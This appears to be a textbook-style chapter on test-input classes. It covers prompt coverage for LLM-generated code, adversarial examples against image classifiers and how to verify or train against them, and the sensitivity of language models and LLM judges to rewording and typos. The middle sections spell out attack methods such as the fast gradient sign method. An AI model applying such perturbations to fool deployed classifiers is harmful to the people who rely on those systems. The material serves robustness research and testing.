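Developers increasingly describe a program in a prompt and let a language model write the code, so the prompt serves as the specification. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring whether the tests for such a program exercise each requirement in the prompt. One of its examples asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result, converts it to binary, and returns −1 if n is greater than m. If the generated code omits the last requirement, tests with (n, m) = (1, 5) and (7, 13) still run every line and pass. Only a test with n greater than m, such as (7, 5), reveals the omission, but it does not increase statement coverage because the code contains no line for this case.

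To find such gaps, Tambon and colleagues split the prompt into requirements. They show a language model the whole prompt and one test, and ask whether the test follows from the prompt. The model's surprise, written H, is higher the less probable it considers "yes". They then adjust the model's attention so that one requirement has more influence, and measure the surprise again. Test T covers requirement Rᵢ if

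H(T, with Rᵢ emphasised) − H(T) < τ,

where τ is a threshold of zero or slightly less. The idea is that emphasising a relevant requirement makes the test less surprising, while emphasising an irrelevant one distracts the model. Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

Tambon and colleagues had a language model write more tests for programs with faults that the existing tests had missed. When they marked in the prompt the requirements those tests did not cover, the new tests detected 43 of 88 faults in one collection of programming tasks and 39 of 68 in another. When they marked the uncovered lines of code instead, the new tests detected 16 in each.

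The comparison probably overstates the advantage of prompt coverage. In the first collection, the code-guided tests included inputs that made the faulty program behave differently from a correct one for 54 of the 88 faults, but the tests detected only 16. The model had seen the faulty code and may often have copied the code's wrong answers into the tests. Tambon and colleagues also caution that attention may not reflect how a model reasons.

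Prompt coverage measures whether some test touched a requirement, which helps find neglected ones, but it does not measure whether all the inputs under that requirement behave alike. Suppose the generated function returns −1 only when n exceeds m by exactly 2. The test with n = 7 and m = 5 passes and covers the requirement, but the function gives the wrong answer for n = 9 and m = 5.

The experiments also concern programs that a language model writes, rather than the model's answers to users. If a developer applied the same measure to a chatbot instructed never to recommend a dangerous dose, they could at best learn that some test prompts were about doses. They would still not know whether the chatbot handles untested questions about doses as safely as the tested ones.

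## What do adversarial examples show about inputs that look alike?

Testers can't get usable input classes from a neural network's code or its neurons, and grouping images by how they look to people doesn't reliably work either. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that image classifiers can give different labels to two images that people can't tell apart.

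### Failing inputs next to passing ones

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network err. Write x for the image, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and f(x) for the label that the network gives it. The search looks for a list of changes r that

minimises ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

where ‖r‖ is the Euclidean length of the change, l is a wrong label chosen in advance, and every value in x + r must stay between 0 and 1. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they used an optimisation algorithm that adjusts all the pixels together, a little at a time, to make the wrong label more probable. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

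"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports adversarial examples for every image tried, on every network studied. For AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, the average change in pixel values over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People could hardly see the difference, but AlexNet labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich".

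A comparison with random noise suggests why ordinary tests had missed these failures. The table shows results for a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

| Change to the training images | Typical change per pixel | Images the network gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 5% |
| Adversarial change | 0.058 | 100% |

The 100% failure rate follows from the method, which looks for a change large enough to make the network misclassify each image. The small size of those changes matters more, since noise five times as large caused errors on only one image in twenty. In another test, Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got about half of them right.

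A class such as "pictures that people read as a 7" is therefore not homogeneous, because it can contain a failing input right beside a passing one. Boundary value analysis offers little help because there was a failing image close to every image that anyone tried, whereas the wrongly priced orders in the pricing program lay on one known border, at exactly £200.

Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool a newly trained one. Examples made for one digit-recognition network fooled a second, smaller one on 20% of images, although larger random changes caused the second network no errors. Many of the examples also fooled networks trained on a completely different set of digit images.

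### Why random tests miss them

Early attempts to explain adversarial examples blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause them. Consider a classifier that computes a score by multiplying each of n pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. If every value changes by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the effects add up. The score rises by

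ε × n × m,

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the score rises by 150,528 × ε × m. If the changes have random signs instead, most of their effects cancel. The typical change in the score is then only about √150,528, or 388, times ε and a typical weight.

Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and the label changes if the score rises by 0.5. Let ε be 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, and ignore pixels that are already fully dark or bright. Shifting each of the 150,528 input values by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by 150,528 × 0.001 ÷ 255 ≈ 0.59, which is enough to change the label. Shifting each value by ε in a random direction typically moves the score by only √150,528 × 0.001 ÷ 255 ≈ 0.0015, less than 1/300 of the rise needed.

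The directed change doesn't have to match the sign of every weight. The label changes whenever at least about 92% of the signs match, and more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ patterns of signs do. But there are about 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ patterns in total, so a random one has less than a 1 in 10²⁷⁰⁰⁰ chance of changing the label. Random sampling around the image will therefore practically never find a failure, even though anyone who knows the weights can construct one immediately.

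Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the same shortcut works on them. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the network's training error J responds to each pixel and changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases J:

change = ε × sign(∇ₓJ).

This single step, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, made one kind of network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. Similar networks misclassified about 1% of unaltered digits. People could still read the altered digits easily, but the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. On small colour photographs, the error rate was 87% with ε = 0.1.

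The linear explanation is not quite right in detail. It implies that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that networks are less linear along the adversarial direction than along random ones. The contrast between directed and random changes still holds, because Szegedy and colleagues had already measured it on real networks.

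### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The linear explanation shows how small changes can add up, but not why a network should give weight to patterns that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that such patterns help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function g that turns an image x into a number. If y is +1 for one category and −1 for the other, the feature is useful when the average of y × g(x) is positive. It is robustly useful when that average stays positive after someone makes the worst permitted change to each image. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robustly useful.

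To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For example, they altered a picture of a dog slightly so that an existing network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the altered patterns were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

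On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the new network classified 63.3% of test pictures correctly when the experimenters chose the wrong labels at random. In a harder version, every category had one fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled cats. A network that learned from what the pictures visibly showed would then get nearly every test picture wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

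If this explanation is correct, sorting inputs into classes by eye ignores information that the network uses, and two pictures that look identical to a person can differ greatly in that information. It would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns. Comparing the answers of several such networks would miss the errors they share.

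Other researchers dispute how much the explanation covers. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural image features are. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples exploit no useful pattern, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of learned weights. When a developer retrains on the same data, failures due to useful patterns are likely to persist, but blind spots may move, so a test suite that caught them in one version may miss them in the next.

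### Errors under noise imply errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, offered an explanation that needs no special features. Take an image that the classifier gets right and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value. If the classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy versions, and its score is linear, the nearest failing image lies at distance

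d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve to its left. For an error rate of 1%, that point is −2.33.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so adding noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves it a distance of about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy versions, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original image, more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy version. Lowering the error rate to one in a million increases that distance only to 0.48.

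Ford and colleagues found that real networks roughly follow this formula. In one example, a network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda picture as a poodle. The noisy versions were typically at a distance of 31.4 from the original. The formula predicted a misclassified image at a distance of 0.246, and a directed search found one at 0.189.

A theorem also shows that, for any network, if a share μ of the noisy versions fail, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy versions lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of a failing input. A linear classifier is the best case, because any other shape of the failing set brings the failures at least as close. The theorem covers only noisy images, so the claim about the clean image rests on the experiments.

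This explanation connects homogeneity to an ordinary error rate. For most noisy images to be at least a distance of 1 from any failure, with σ still at 0.1, the error rate under noise would have to be below about 10⁻²³. A tester can use random tests to show that a classifier is far from this standard, but could not practically run enough of them to show that it has met it.

### Proving that a small neighbourhood is uniform

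A tester can instead try to prove that a class is uniform, if the class is small enough. A decision is locally robust at x within a distance ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) defines the maximum safe radius of an input as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Distance is often measured as Euclidean distance or as the largest change to any single value. Finding an adversarial example at distance 0.3 shows that the radius is at most 0.3, and a proof that there are none within 0.1 shows that it is at least 0.1. A failed attack proves nothing about the radius because, as *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, the search may have missed an adversarial example.

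If the network's decision is locally robust and the right answer is the same throughout the neighbourhood, one passed test proves that every input in the neighbourhood passes. The uniformity hypothesis of Bernot and colleagues then holds in that neighbourhood and doesn't have to be assumed.

The thermometer network shows how such a proof works. It raises an alarm if ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) exceeds 3. Suppose the readings a and b are 20 and 15, and each may be off by up to 0.5 degrees. Then a − b lies between 4 and 6, so the first unit outputs a − b and the second outputs 0. Their sum is at least 4, so the network raises the alarm for every pair of readings in the neighbourhood.

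With readings of 20 and 19 and possible errors of 0.8, the same method cannot rule out an alarm. The difference a − b lies between −0.6 and 2.6, so the first unit can output up to 2.6 and the second up to 0.6, and the method allows a score of 3.2. But the two units can never be on at once. If the verifier treats the two cases separately, it finds a maximum score of 2.6 and proves that the network never raises the alarm. Splitting cases in this way makes the proof exact, but a network with n undecided units may require up to 2ⁿ cases.

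This second proof also shows that a network can be locally robust and still wrong. The neighbourhood includes the readings 20.8 and 18.2, which differ by 2.6 degrees, so the specification requires an alarm. The network raises no alarm anywhere in the neighbourhood, so its decision is wrong for these readings. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by assuming that a person would give every image in the chosen region the same label. That assumption is reasonable for tiny changes but becomes less so as the region grows.

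Even a tiny region contains far more images than anyone could test. If each value in a 224 by 224 colour image may stay the same or move one step up or down, the region contains about 10⁷¹⁸²⁰ images, and one proof covers them all. But there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images of that size. The proof usually won't cover a second photograph of the same pedestrian taken a moment later, because its values will differ by far more than one step.

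Each new photograph therefore needs its own proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) computes the safe radius for 1,000 handwritten digits to within 0.001 by running a verifier at one distance after another. Starting from a range of 0 to 1 and halving it each time takes about ten proofs per digit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that this annual competition for verifiers limits each set of problems to six hours, which might mean 100 images with 3.6 minutes each. They still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

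Many verification methods implicitly assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. An input very close to the boundary between two labels can therefore get a different label depending on the software that runs the network.

Another approach is to design networks for which it is easy to prove that nearby inputs get the same label. Suppose a classifier's label depends on whether its score is positive, and the score can change by at most K for each unit of distance. Then all inputs within a distance of |s|/K of an input with score s get the same label. For an ordinary network, the best easily computed value of K is the product of the values for all the layers, which can be too large to be useful. Ten layers with a value of 2 each give K = 1,024. Designers therefore build layers with a value of 1.

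Most networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters until Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion in *LipNeXt*. They measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within a given distance alters the classification. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that this is a lower bound on the share of images that actually resist every such change. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where the one tested failed.

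### Training against adversarial examples

Developers can also try to remove the failing inputs. In adversarial training, they look for a harmful change to each training image and teach the network the right label for the altered image. If L measures the network's error, the aim is to minimise the average of

max L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

instead of the average of L(x, y). Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9% in this way. Adding random changes of the same size during training left it at 86.2%, as the calculation with random signs would suggest.

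Later defences often seemed more robust than they were. Some only made J so insensitive to changes in the pixels that the usual searches missed inputs the model still got wrong. Researchers now commonly test defences with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of this research, AutoAttack lowered the reported robustness of more than 50 models, often by over ten percentage points.

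*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained networks from a public ranking with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust network for each of three image collections. One of these, ImageNet, consists of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The fractions in the table are the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

| Collection and permitted change | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
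|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The difference between the two middle columns measures how often homogeneity fails. The network classifies 78.8% of the ImageNet images correctly, but for 16.7% of all images an attack finds a failing version nearby. So at least 21% of its passed tests have a failing neighbour within 4/255. The figures for the other two collections are 20% and 40%. These networks do best on this measure, and their developers trained them to resist this sort of change.

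The newest network in that ranking dates from 2024, but more recent work doesn't suggest that the problem is close to being solved. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of about 5% under a combination of attacks for a smaller network, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images. More data and larger networks help only slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models against random changes, masked areas, inserted objects and shifts in style. Ten times as much training data reduced the success rate of these attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%.

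Robustness depends heavily on the size of the permitted change. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47% to 11% as the permitted change increased across four sizes.

### Existence and frequency

An adversarial example may, however, be so improbable in ordinary use that it adds practically nothing to the failure rate. Adversarial examples come from a deliberate search, and the digit network in the first table made no errors under moderate random noise. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of safety ignores how often each input occurs.

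The objection is right about failure rates. A single adversarial example refutes the claim that no input in a class fails, but it is compatible with a system that fails less than once in a million ordinary uses. Reducing the number of adversarial examples can even make ordinary performance worse. The most robust ImageNet network in the table errs on 21.2% of unaltered images, and the best ordinary classifier on 9%. Suppose every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, and a share s of all inputs are attacks. The two failure rates are then

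robust network: 21.2% + 16.7% × s
ordinary classifier: 9% + 91% × s.

The ordinary classifier fails less often until about 16% of inputs are attacks. That threshold would be lower for two networks of the same design, which Bunzel finds differ by an average of 8.5 points on unaltered ImageNet images. But a developer who cares only about the overall failure rate may reasonably choose the network with more adversarial examples.

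Small changes can also cause errors when nobody is attacking. Ford and colleagues tested a network on photographs with heavy random noise, and it classified 57% correctly. When they tested it on compressed JPEG versions of the same noisy photographs, accuracy dropped to 10%, although people could hardly see the difference. JPEG compression is an ordinary operation, and nobody had searched for a harmful change.

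Resistance to attacks does not guarantee resistance to ordinary changes either, so a tester has to measure the two separately. In the same study, adversarial training helped against noise and blur, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast fell from 86% to 55%.

The share of inputs that will be attacks is also harder to estimate than the share that will be blurred photographs, because attackers choose their inputs after the developer finishes testing. Language models and the agents built on them have the same problem, since people have found deliberately altered inputs that make them fail.

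## How much do a language model's answers change when only the wording changes?

Adversarial examples usually come from a deliberate search, but people who use a language model vary their inputs without trying to make it fail. One asks "What is the capital of Australia?", another asks "Which city is Australia's capital?", and a third mistypes a word. These prompts all need the same answer, so a tester would put them in one class and test a single wording. The class is homogeneous only if the model is about equally likely to fail on every wording. Prompt sensitivity means that a model's outputs or scores change with a prompt's wording or layout even though the prompt's meaning stays the same.

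### Early findings and a dispute about scoring

Researchers first measured prompt sensitivity through scores on benchmarks, which are collections of test questions with known answers. Each question is placed in a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout around it. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues found that trivial changes to the format could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, as Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recount in *Same Question, Different Answers*. In a large 2024 study, Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the instructions significantly changed both the models' accuracy and their ranking, so a developer choosing a model by its score might have chosen a different one after rewording the instructions.

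Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity came from the way testers scored the answers. On multiple-choice questions, testers often count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, instead of letting it write an answer. On other questions, a program may look for the answer in an expected form and mark everything else wrong. Both methods can penalise a model that would have given the right answer in its own words.

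Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts, while the questions stayed the same. One template might label the options with letters and another with numbers. Hua and colleagues scored the responses by the conventional methods where these existed, and also with a judge, which is a language model that evaluates other models' outputs. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and checked whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

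The difference was largest for Gemma-2, a small model from Google, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point.

The rankings became steadier too. Under conventional scoring, switching from letters to numbers completely reversed the order of four models on ARC-Challenge. The table shows how closely the templates agreed on their ranking. A value of 1 means all templates ranked the models identically, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

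| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the models' ranking still depended considerably on the template. Small models may score close together on such questions, so a few changed answers can reorder them.

Scoring can be improved without a judge. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the conventional program could already detect when two differently written expressions were equal. Its rankings were as stable as the judge's, at 0.96 for both.

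Scoring problems therefore probably inflated many early estimates. But Hua and colleagues used newer models, so their results can't show how much of the 76-point gap was real. Scoring by meaning also doesn't suit every purpose. If a booking system can only process a single letter from the model, a correct answer in any other form is a failure.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

The half-point standard deviation describes the average over a whole benchmark, but homogeneity is about each question's results under all its wordings. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The table gives the share of questions on which the 12 answers were all right or all wrong.

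| Benchmark | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which may be a fair summary for comparing models. But answers differed between templates on 80 of the 300 questions, and on nearly half of those from GPQA Diamond, although only the text around the question had changed. A tester who used a single template would not have seen this. A question counts among the 80 if even one of its 12 answers differs, however, so most pairs of templates agreed more often than the table might suggest.

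Averages can stay stable because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose two randomly chosen templates give different results on a share d of N questions, and the changes on different questions are independent. The standard deviation of the score across templates is then about

√(d / 2N).

With d = 20% and N = 1,000, this is one percentage point, even though the results from a typical pair of templates differ on 200 questions. A longer benchmark makes the score vary even less, but it doesn't make any single answer more reliable.

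Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge fit this pattern. If about 90% of the sampled answers were right, the annotators' figures imply that two templates disagree on roughly 4% of questions. On 1,000 questions, that would produce a standard deviation of 0.45 points, close to the half point Hua and colleagues measured.

Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, which is closer to what happens when different people ask the same thing. They tested 13 models with random sampling switched off. For factual questions, they labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, then compared the label for the original wording with the most common label across all wordings of that question.

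The next table shows the result for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on SimpleQA. The counts are approximate and calculated from the published percentages.

| | Most wordings right | Most wordings not right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording right | 353 | 45 | 398 |
| Original wording not right | 46 | 596 | 642 |
| Total | 399 | 641 | 1,040 |

When only the wording changed, GPT-4.1's number of correct answers rose from 398 to 399, but 91 answers switched between correct and not correct. About 54 others switched between incorrect and not attempted. In total, about 14% of the labels changed, while accuracy changed by 0.1 percentage points.

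A correct answer to the original wording is still useful evidence. Without any test, the chance that GPT-4.1 gets most wordings of a SimpleQA question right is 38%. The chance rises to 89% after a pass on the original wording and falls to 7% after a failure. But a pass doesn't guarantee that the model will answer every wording correctly, as it would if the class of wordings were homogeneous. GPT-4.1 answered only 25.0% of the questions correctly in every wording, so it failed at least one other wording of about a third of the questions it got right in the original wording.

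Faghih and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and two mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K contains school word problems and MATH-500 harder competition problems. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Benchmark | Original wording right | Average over all wordings | Every wording right | Majority label differs from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
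| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 9.1% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% | 4.9% |

Smaller models were often less stable. In the Qwen-3 family, the majority label differed from the original on 17.7% of GSM8K questions for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and on 4.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Some combinations of model and task showed little sensitivity to wording. When the 32-billion model reasoned at length before answering, it got every original MATH-500 question right and answered 93.6% of them correctly in every wording, in a sample of at most 152 questions. The same reasoning didn't help on SimpleQA, where 20.5% of labels changed with it and 15.0% without.

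These benchmarks are public, so models may do better on the original wording because they saw it during training. This could explain part of the lower average accuracy on paraphrases. It doesn't explain the many questions that a model got wrong in the original wording but right in most others, so Faghih and colleagues doubt that memorisation accounts for the whole effect.

### Did the paraphrases keep the meaning?

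A paraphrase that changes the question can make a consistent model look inconsistent. If "How many apples are left?" becomes "How many apples did she eat?", the model should give a different number. To guard against this, Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote the paraphrases, also judge whether each one asked for exactly the same information as the original. A separate model checked that each version implied the other. People also reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic check on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs and 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs.

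An error rate of a few per cent matters a great deal for some of the measures. GSM8K questions had 8.44 paraphrases on average. If 7.6% of the paraphrases changed the question, and the errors were independent, the share of questions with at least one faulty paraphrase would be about

1 − 0.924^8.44 ≈ 49%.

GPT-4.1 answered every wording correctly on 70% of GSM8K questions. Faulty paraphrases alone could account for all or most of the other 30%, and for the drop in average accuracy from 94.0% to 89.7%. They affect the measure based on the most common label less, because one bad paraphrase out of eight or nine rarely changes which label is most common.

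When Faghih and colleagues kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, human agreement with the check rose to about 97.7%. The share of GSM8K questions on which the majority label differed from the original fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. It stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5 and rose slightly for the smallest Qwen-3 model. So the weaker models' instability on GSM8K appears to be real, but faulty paraphrases may have caused a third to a half of the already small effect for the stronger models.

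Faghih and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because real users' wording varies more than a filtered set of paraphrases does. That is plausible for factual questions, where people agreed with the check on 97% to 98% of pairs. For strong models on GSM8K, the two sources of error shift the estimate in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which is larger.

### Typing errors

Users also make typos that don't hide their meaning from a human reader. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imitated these by adding one typo to each of 10% of the words in a prompt. They either replaced a character with one from a neighbouring key, as in "expkains", or swapped two adjacent characters, as in "meltde". The models they tested included GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026. They ran it with reasoning switched off and with a high level of reasoning,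 on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (practical common sense) and HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues).

| Benchmark | No reasoning: unaltered | Wrong keys | Swapped characters | High reasoning: unaltered | Wrong keys | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88% | 77% | 87% | 89% | 70% | 86% |
| PIQA | 95% | 79% | 88% | 91% | 83% | 90% |
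| HellaSwag | 83% | 77% | 86% | 86% | 63% | 78% |
| GSM8K | 97% | 93% | 82% | 96% | 87% | 73% |
| Average | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

With 100 questions per benchmark, a difference of a few points in a single row means little. Swapped characters even seem to improve GPT-5.4's HellaSwag score by three points when reasoning is off. But the averages rest on 400 questions, so a drop of nine points or more is unlikely to be chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the damage worse, since wrong keys lower scores by 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without. The evidence for this is weaker, because even if the four sets of results were independent, the 5.4-point gap would have a standard error of about 3.5 and could be chance.

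Swapping characters in a mathematics problem can also change its correct answer. If 15 becomes 51, a model that solves the altered problem correctly is still marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested four smaller models on GSM8K problems that the models had solved before the characters were swapped. When the swap affected a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it didn't. Part of the drop on GSM8K therefore comes from changed questions, but swaps in ordinary words also substantially reduced these models' accuracy.

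Changes that used familiar words affected accuracy much less than misspellings did. In samples of 1,000 GSM8K questions, adding "um" or "you know" to prompts lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy only from 84.5% to 84.0%, while swapping characters lowered it to 56.9%. In a smaller test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing words with ones that sound the same changed the GSM8K score by only one or two points. A tester would therefore learn more by treating misspelt prompts as a separate class than by grouping all harmless-looking changes together.

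### Wording or chance?

Language models usually sample their answers, so an answer that changes after a rewording might have changed anyway. To attribute the change to the wording, a tester has to know how often the model's answer changes when the prompt stays the same.

Suppose the model's failure probability is a for one wording and b for another. If the tester samples one answer to each, one succeeds and the other fails with probability

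a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

If the tester instead samples two answers to the same wording, and averages over both wordings, they disagree with probability

a(1 − a) + b(1 − b).

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (a − b)². Rewording therefore adds disagreement exactly when the two failure probabilities differ. In each row of this table the average failure probability is 20%:

| Failure probabilities of the two wordings | Disagreement, same wording | Disagreement, different wordings | Added by rewording |
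|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 32% | 32% | 0 points |
| 10% and 30% | 30% | 34% | 4 points |
| 0% and 40% | 24% | 40% | 16 points |

In the top row, nearly a third of answers change after a rewording, even though the class is perfectly homogeneous. A tester who looked only at the third column could hardly tell the three classes apart and might blame the wording for differences that come almost entirely from sampling.

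Faghih and colleagues report an "IID-mismatch rate" (IID stands for "independent and identically distributed"), which they define as the probability that two randomly drawn paraphrases of a question get different labels. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA the rate is 14%, about the same as the share of questions whose majority label differed from the original. This similarity doesn't show that rewording a question changes the answer no more than repeating it does, because both figures measure sensitivity to wording. Faghih and colleagues state that they did not study repeated sampling from the same prompt, so their results leave open how much variation paraphrasing adds to that from resampling.

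The researchers switched off random sampling so that only the wording would vary. This removes most of the noise, but it can make a small change in probability look large. Suppose a model must choose between two words and gives the right one a probability of 51%. Without sampling, it always picks the more probable word, so a paraphrase that lowers this probability to 49% makes it always wrong instead of always right. With sampling, the same paraphrase would raise the failure probability only from 49% to 51%. An answer that flips without sampling can therefore mean either that the wording makes a large difference or that the model was nearly undecided.

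If a system runs without sampling and its answer flips when only the wording changes, the flip is a real failure, and the two wordings don't belong in the same homogeneous class. If a chatbot samples its answers, the tester would have to repeat each wording many times to find out whether the wording caused the flip. Sampling noise is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.4's results with typing errors, because repeating a prompt changes answers in both directions and doesn't change the expected accuracy.

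### When the judge depends on wording

Testers increasingly let a language model decide whether an answer counts as a failure, as Hua and colleagues did. If the judge's verdict depends on how the tester phrases the instructions, the measured failure rate depends on it too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this in *JudgeSense*, and they included the baseline that the paraphrase study lacks. They gave 25 judges a total of 880 items that people had already labelled. Each item came with two differently worded instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and the judge received each version twice. The extra disagreement due to wording is

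agreement between identical prompts − agreement between reworded prompts.

The table gives the averages across judges.

| Judge's task | Extra disagreement after rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

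Rewording added disagreement on all four tasks. Models from the same company tend to share training data and methods, so the 25 judges provide less evidence than 25 unrelated models would. After accounting for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show an effect above two points, the smallest they consider meaningful in practice, only for coherence and factual correctness.

For decisions with two possible outcomes, the extra disagreement is the average of (a − b)², where a and b are the probabilities of a given verdict under the two wordings. An average of 5.7% could come from moderate shifts on many statements or complete reversals on a few. Most of the judges gave the same verdict nearly every time they were given the same prompt, so it probably comes from reversals on about one statement in 18.

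Language models used as judges varied widely in how much rewording a prompt changed their answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave identical coherence ratings whenever Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated a prompt, but changed a third of its ratings when they reworded it. Claude Opus 4.7's judgments matched on 91.6% of identical prompts and 73.6% of reworded ones. Rewording affected Gemini 3.7 Flash less, with 90.2% and 84.0%, and on factual statements it reached 99.2% and 97.6%. Rewording had almost no effect on Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, when it chose between two responses.

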